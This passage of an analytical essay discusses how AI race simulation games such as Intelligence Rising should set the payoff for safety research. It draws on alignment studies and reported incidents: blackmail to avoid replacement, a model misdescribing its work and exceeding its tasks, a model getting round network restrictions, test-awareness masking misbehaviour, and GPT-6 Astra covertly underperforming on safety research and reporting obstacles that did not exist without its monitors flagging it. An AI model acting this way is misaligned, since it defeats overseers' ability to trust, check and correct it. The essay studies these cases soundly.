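The lowered figure and the two older ones together imply a 29 to 39 per cent chance that at least one proves catastrophic, if the three are independent. A designer still couldn't put that range into a payoff rule, because it doesn't specify how much safety work the developers do. She would need at least two estimates from the same expert, one for a small safety effort and one for a large one.

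Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he agrees that nobody yet knows how to align a superhuman system, but argues that humans don't have to do it directly. They need an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. That AI can then work on aligning its successors. On his argument, human methods only have to work for systems much less capable than a superhuman one.

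Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that existing techniques are not on course to stop a powerful AI from killing everyone. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk of that below near-certainty, and that developers who managed this could probably get it below 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. This is close to a threshold rule with a very high threshold, so a designer who agrees with him shouldn't give a company 10 percentage points for its first safety researcher and another 10 for its second.

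### Fixing failures that researchers can measure

Leike's optimism rests largely on results from Anthropic's own models. In the alignment tests, one AI puts the model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI judges how it behaves. By this measure, the Claude models that Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were each better aligned than their predecessors. Anthropic also made extra training data to address "agentic misalignment", in which a model harms people to pursue its own goals, for instance by blackmailing them to avoid being replaced. From the September model onward, the rate of agentic misalignment in tests was essentially zero.

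If that were the whole problem, the payoff rule would have a steep early return, and a modest safety team would be enough.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents research ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and agents couldn't train the model to copy a stronger one.

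They scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a test:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across three to five tests, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. Shares of 90, 90 and 10 per cent have an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. A game designer could combine different kinds of safety work in the same way, so that a company couldn't make up for neglecting one kind by excelling at another.

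The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up reduced the failure but did not eliminate it, closing only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the 23 per cent fell to 17. That comparison used a single run of each version, so it is weak evidence for a game rule under which shared safety findings help everyone.

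Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents found something better than the humans' proposals on all seven failures the humans addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The experiment is better evidence that trial and error has become easy than that the agents have better ideas.

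Running many trials depends on quick feedback. At 30 minutes per method, five agents working in parallel can complete the training for 150 methods in 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after the AI had worked for three days, the same number of trials would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues expect feedback on harder failures to be slow, and worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability. In a game, the same ten researchers might therefore achieve less each turn as the AI becomes more capable.

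AI also makes researchers more productive, which has the opposite effect. In an informal poll that Leike reports, alignment managers would have given up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. A manager willing to give up 25 per cent values 75 people with the tools at least as much as 100 without them.

Another experiment tested something like Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent for alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten failures Sonnet was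 trying to fix.

### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes misdescribed what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not publicly identify.

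The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. An AI that persists may also be more likely to push past a limit, though Jain did not say that one change caused the other.

The case supports a rule under which safety work takes time, since a failed test stopped a planned OpenAI release. OpenAI also held back a system because of immediate safety concerns, which no team did in the games covered by *Strategic Insights*. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and was not deciding whether to deploy the last and most powerful AI in a race, so it had less to lose by waiting than a player on the final turn does.

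A newer model can also be less aligned than the one before it. A game leaves this out if it carries a company's safety score forward unchanged from one system to the next. The designer could instead lower the score with each new system and make the company do new work to recover what it lost.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement about its safety procedures. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI now requires a "safety case", which gathers evidence throughout training that a model is aligned, and accepts that this slows releases. The public reports don't give a figure for the delay. The company had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, after one of them got round its network restrictions on 20 September. Eleven days would make little difference in one of Intelligence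 Rising's two-year rounds, but it is about an eighth of a three-month round.

### Whether a good score means a safe model

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. He thinks the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder.

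Some simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

measured rate of misbehaviour = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks, recognises half its tests, and behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5 per cent. If its successor also scores 5 per cent but recognises 80 per cent of its tests, the successor misbehaves in 25 per cent of real tasks. In practice, a model may not behave perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for Astra.

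Better results on alignment tests aren't always explained by models recognizing the tests. Leike's team found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the resulting model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike concluded that this awareness played a fairly minor part in Anthropic's progress during 2025, but he did not claim to know whether the same was true of other companies' models.

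An AI that does safety research can also do it badly without anybody noticing. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI researchers who saw Astra abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking checklist when the researchers described the work as safety research, compared with 16 per cent when they described it as capability research. The difference grew by half when they added an instruction to be careful.

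Marcus Williams, who commented on the findings, said there was no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. He thought it more likely that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. Nate Soares of MIRI concluded that developers don't understand what is going on inside the model and should back off. Williams's explanation fits the effect of the instruction to be careful, but the practical problem is the same even if he is wrong. At these rates, a player who assigned ten units of AI labour to safety would get the equivalent of about six, and might not know it.

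In November 2025, Hubinger wrote that misaligned behaviour had so far been easy to detect, partly because models put their bad reasoning in writing. In most of Astra's sessions, however, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the underperformance. This is a step towards the harder problem that worried Hubinger.

Even an AI that is trying to help can make mistakes that nobody catches. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check. Automated research could therefore look convincing but contain serious errors, leaving a company confident that it has aligned a system when it hasn't. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in their experiment by choosing failures that already had tests. Their agents still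 cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Nearly all these results come from people working at or with the companies that made the models. OpenAI has begun to allow outside checks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of alignment, safeguards and monitoring there. A game could let a company pay for such an assessment, which rivals and governments can trust more than the company's own.

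### From present systems to much stronger ones

Hubinger and Leike stress that people can still read and understand what current models do. When a fix fails, researchers can usually see the failure and try again. If they can't follow a system's work, they may have to get its training right without reliable feedback. Researchers achieved the success rate on today's models in the easier case, where they can follow the work.

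The larger models in the Chen experiment don't settle the question either. A model 4.7 times the size of a very small one is still far from superhuman, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

Small losses can also compound. A fix that keeps 99 per cent of its effect each time AI advances by one step would keep about 90 per cent after ten steps, while one that keeps 95 per cent each time would keep about 60 per cent. A noisy test over a single step could easily miss that difference, and these estimates hold only if the fix never suddenly stops working.

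Researchers can get some evidence in advance from "model organisms", AI systems they deliberately make misaligned in order to study. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes these as toy settings where researchers can measure whether an alignment method succeeds. Hubinger wants to use them to study training on long real-world tasks before it becomes common. The results could help a game designer choose between rules, but only to the extent that the artificial failures resemble those that arise by accident.

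The following invented odds show what present evidence leaves open. Each figure is the chance that a system is safe.

| World | Present-day AI, little safety work | Present-day AI, much safety work | Superhuman AI, little safety work | Superhuman AI, much safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 60% | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Intermediate | 60% | 95% | 10% | 60% |
| Hard | 60% | 95% | 1% | 3% |

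The three worlds are identical for present-day AI, so a designer could not work out which one she is in even if she measured today's systems perfectly. She can use experiments to choose the figures for present-day AI, but for superhuman AI a range is much easier to justify than a single number.

The designer could pick one of the three worlds at random at the start of each game. If each is equally likely, a superhuman AI with much safety work behind it has a 53 per cent chance of being safe on average. Somebody who gives the hard world half the weight and splits the rest equally would put the chance at 40 per cent. If the designer publishes the weights along with the odds, that person can change the weights and otherwise play the same game.

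## What players and researchers can learn from the outcomes

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2025, is the main study of how these games turn out. It covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, totaling almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

The evidence comes from the three facilitators, who also helped design the game. They took part in a structured elicitation, a process that uses set questions and steps to draw out what people know. They answered questions about what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views.

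The facilitators refreshed their memories with 17 record forms, each containing an account of one game and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and international agreements, by their prominence in it. For about a quarter of the games, they also had a report written for the client. They then grouped the answers from their three separate lists on a shared online board. The study therefore reports patterns that three experienced people remember, and it mostly describes how often these occurred with phrases such as "often" and "in quite a few games" rather than counts.

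Two of its findings concern the payoff of safety research. No team chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI over imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Yet games frequently ended better when players paused AI development before reaching AGI or comprehensive AI services.

These findings are compatible because teams refuse to delay once they have a system to release, whereas players pause before anyone has one. China's years of safety validation in the Singapore Agreement game are a borderline case, because China waited before full deployment but had planned to from the start.

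### Why no team delayed

The study doesn't report how many teams faced the choice. Some games ended before anyone could deploy, for instance because one side had gained a decisive advantage in cyber power. If 43 independent teams had the choice and none delayed, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence range for the true rate of delay would be about 7 per cent. With only 20 teams, it would be 14 per cent. Delay is rare in this game either way, but there are several possible reasons.

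One possible reason teams deployed is competitive pressure. In quite a few games, the second-place team attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. A leader that waits gives its rivals another turn to attack or steal. If this is why teams deployed, the finding is relevant to real companies whose rivals are equally close and aggressive.

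Many of these decisions also came on the last turn. Suppose a system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe now and would have an 85 per cent chance after another round of safety work, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival wins or steals the system during that round. Waiting gives the team about a 77 per cent chance of a safe victory (0.9 × 0.85), so it should wait. On the last turn, a team that waits finishes the game without winning. If it cares only about winning, it should deploy even if the chance of safety is 7 per cent instead of 70. A real company that postpones a release can still release the system next year.

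Making the end of the game unpredictable doesn't help much. If the facilitator rolled dice to decide whether to play on, waiting would be the better choice in this example only if the chance of another round was at least 92 per cent. Promising an epilogue would be more effective. The facilitator would narrate the next two years, and a team that waited would make its safety roll at the improved odds.

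The victory conditions also favour deployment. A team can win by deploying a safe system or by dominating the others, but not by sensibly holding back. One of the US players in the Singapore Agreement game noticed that if they cared enough about the world's survival, they would be indifferent to who won, but felt they shouldn't act on this because they wanted to keep the game fun and competitive. That player's decisions are therefore weak evidence of what they would do in government.

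A blog post from HvA, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, reports something similar from interviews with players of another AI strategy game. One interviewee suggested that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to achieve.

But players also pressed ahead when the game had no formal victory conditions. Avin and colleagues found that in almost all games of the early tabletop version, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. This evidence comes from a small number of games and concerns research rather than deployment. Including a technology tree in the game may also encourage players to advance through it.

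Finally, the teams may have thought their odds were good. A team that believes its system is 95 per cent likely to be safe has little to gain by waiting, and the Alphabet player in the Singapore Agreement game was fairly confident after doing so much safety research. The study doesn't report the deploying teams' own estimates of their odds, so readers can't tell whether those teams were confident or reckless.

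A designer could investigate by changing one thing at a time. She could put every rival two rounds behind the leader, guarantee two more rounds after the first possible deployment, let all teams share a victory if the world survives, or tell the deploying team that its chance of success is only 50 per cent. Whichever change made teams delay deployment would suggest why they hadn't delayed before. Until somebody tries this, the finding is weak evidence of how strongly competition would push a real company to deploy, because the last turn or the victory conditions could have produced the same result without competition.

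### How much a pause proves

According to *Strategic Insights*, pausing helps because it gives players time to verify safety before capabilities advance too far. The paper adds that such caution often prevented catastrophe in the games but is perhaps less realistic.

Much of this benefit follows from the rules, because a pause gives teams more turns to complete safety technologies, which improve the final roll. In the earlier example of a company missing two safety technologies, one turn of work raised its chance of a safe system from 70 to 84 per cent. Anyone with the table of odds can calculate that gain without running the game.

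A designer who believed that the most important safety research requires experiments on the advanced system itself could write a different rule that removes the benefit of pausing. Under that rule, players who paused before building the system would wait several years and then face the same odds.

The rules don't determine whether players can agree on a pause and keep to it, and the outcomes are discouraging. Only a few games included an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and in those games at least one party with significant AI resources usually defected. When players started negotiating near the end of a game, under time pressure, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both the United States and China.

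Selection bias is also a problem, because groups that manage to pause may differ from those that don't. Suppose 20 cooperative groups end well 70 per cent of the time and 20 hostile groups end well 30 per cent of the time, whether or not they pause. If 12 of the cooperative groups and 2 of the hostile ones pause, 64 per cent of the games with a pause end well, compared with 42 per cent of those without. A facilitator who remembered these games would conclude that pausing helps, even though the difference comes entirely from which groups paused.

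To measure the effect of the pause itself, a researcher would have to assign it at random, for example by having an outside event halt all capability research in half the games. But the result would only reflect the payoff rule she wrote into the game, which she could check more quickly by reading the rule.

### Behaviour, rules and alignment

Axios wrote that the Intelligence Rising project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technologies. That statement combines three claims that need different evidence.

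The facilitators saw people in these roles race, even when somebody offered them the chance to wait, so the game does give evidence about behaviour. In the game, a system deployed with little safety work is likely to be unsafe because the designers made it so. Playing the game therefore can't show that real systems developed in the same way would be unsafe. If the designers set the chance of safety at 60 per cent, about 26 of 43 deployments will be safe, however hard alignment really is.

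Players' behaviour is the only evidence that play produces, and there is some reason to take it seriously as a guide to real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting the decisions people make in conflicts. Both experts and novices forecast very badly when asked to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When people took on the roles and interacted, their group decisions predicted the real ones much more accurately. The researchers could check those forecasts against what the real parties had done, which nobody can yet do for the deployment of radically transformative AI.

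The behaviour also depends on who is playing. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the participants worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training for such work. Four games were for AI companies and seven were for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people are already worried about AI risk. Most participants were young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America.

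Players who worry about AI deploy it anyway in these games, so less worried executives may do the same. But a real executive also has to answer to a board, lawyers and regulators, and a disaster could kill her. In September 2026, as Rai reported, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, whereas no team in these games delayed deployment for that reason. However, a real executive may have billions of dollars depending on a release, while a player can lose only a game.

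The finding about China shows the same difficulty. The facilitators observed that players in the role of the Chinese government took AI safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. But the players came mainly from the United States and Europe, and the facilitators noted that many were much more comfortable in Western roles. The games therefore show how a mostly Western group of players imagines Chinese leaders, who might behave quite differently.

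### What players take away

The facilitators had the impression that the game could greatly change players' beliefs. It made transformative AI easier to discuss, and many players came away humbler about planning because other teams had wrecked their plans. Players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms early in a game, and usually turned to catastrophic risks later.

The facilitators formed these impressions during and immediately after games, and they ask readers to treat them only as impressions. They may have paid more attention to the players who talked most, and they could not tell whether a new belief lasted until the following week.

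CSER says it surveys participants before and after play to evaluate the game, and that academic publications using the results will follow shortly. *Strategic Insights* also promises a more rigorous evaluation using surveys and interviews, but this does not seem to have appeared yet.

The most important distinction is whether players learned something about how companies compete for time or simply absorbed the game's payoff rule, and even a good survey might not reveal it. Either could leave a player more convinced that an extra year of safety research would make AI much safer.

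No study of Intelligence Rising has reported testing whether players mistake the game's assumptions for facts, but the designers' experience suggests that players might. The designers sped up AI progress in the game to make players take fast progress seriously, using an assumption in the rules to influence what players believed about the world. The odds on the safety roll could also influence players' beliefs, even if nobody intends it.

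The facilitators also report that running the game made them significantly more worried about a race, and especially about direct military conflict, even though they knew they had invented the rules. Some of this added worry is reasonable, since they had watched many groups decide to attack. But they had also spent years watching a world they designed collapse, and anyone would find it hard to separate the two influences.

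However, some evidence suggests that players did not just replace their own forecasts with the game's. They typically arrived with some confidence about how AI would develop, and according to the facilitators, the game made them appreciate how uncertain this is.

A researcher could test whether players adopt the designer's view of alignment by randomly assigning groups to an easy or a hard version of the game, without telling them which. Before and after play, she would ask how likely a real AI company is to build a safe system if it does a great deal of safety research. Suppose both groups average 50 per cent before play, then 65 per cent after the easy version and 40 per cent after the hard one. The 25-point gap would come from the difficulty setting she chose, since the groups would otherwise be alike on average. If there were no gap, she could be more confident that players were learning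 about the race without adopting the designer's view.

### Making the outcomes more informative

The easiest improvement would be to have each player privately write down, before the safety roll, her estimate of the chance that the system is safe and the lowest chance at which she would deploy it. A player who writes 90% and 80% is confident, while one who writes 40% and 20% is willing to take a very large risk. If she writes 40% and 80% but supports deployment anyway, something else is influencing her, such as pressure from her teammates or the fact that it is the last turn.

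Asking players to write down a probability takes a few minutes, and parties to a treaty in Intelligence Rising already answer secretly whether they will defect. The main drawback is that writing "40 per cent" may make a player hesitate when she otherwise wouldn't. A researcher could detect this by asking only half the groups and comparing how the two halves play.

She should also ask players on other teams about the same system. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on their role. Players who run an AI company might honestly think its system is safer than they would if they were playing the government.

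Just before the roll, the facilitator could ask each player whether she would deploy if the chance of safety were 95 per cent, 60 per cent or 10 per cent. This takes a little longer, but with 10 players it gives 30 answers instead of one decision. The answers are not independent, because the players have spent hours together. If nearly everyone would deploy at 10 per cent, better information about alignment would not have changed the outcome.

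Wargamers have long used a similar format called a decision game, in which participants respond to a situation and explain their choices, but nobody has to work out the consequences. According to *Strategic Insights*, the British used decision games in the Second World War, and the games take only an hour or two and work well online. The disadvantage is that players risk nothing when they answer hypothetical questions. A player who says she would wait at 60 per cent may behave differently when a rival is about to win.

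Drawing the difficulty at random takes a researcher much more time. Suppose 10 per cent of teams delay when the facilitator tells them alignment is easy, and 40 per cent delay when told it is hard. A researcher would need about 32 games of each kind, or 64 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. The 43 games in the study took almost four years.

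For players, a random draw takes almost no effort, and the AI 2027 exercise already does something similar by rolling for the AI's goals at the start. But each group sees only one draw, so players who get an easy world and never hear about the others may leave more complacent than they arrived. The facilitator should tell them afterwards which other worlds they could have drawn and how likely each was.

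Publishing the payoff rule would let outsiders see which findings the rules guarantee. For example, a reader could check how much an extra turn of safety work improves the final roll before drawing conclusions from a game in which pausing helped. Showing players exact figures during the game can cause problems. In the *Civilization V* mod, players can use them to put off safety work until the last safe moment. A designer can avoid this by publishing the rule for researchers and asking players not to read it before their first game. She would still have to defend her numbers in public, which would be useful even if uncomfortable.

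The debrief is the obvious place to tell players about a game's assumptions. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that in every Intelligence Rising debrief they pointed out the sped-up timeline as a bias of the game. They did not mention a similar warning about alignment. A facilitator could give one in under a minute: "We assumed that a team with all the safety technologies has a 90 per cent chance of a safe system. Some researchers would put it much higher, and others close to zero."

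Players hear the sentence about assumptions at the end of a session of about four hours, when they are tired and have just watched the world survive or end, so it may make less of an impression than the final roll did. The facilitator could also repeat that roll ten times at the same odds. If the chance of a safe system was 70 per cent, a group that has just won has a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster in those rolls.
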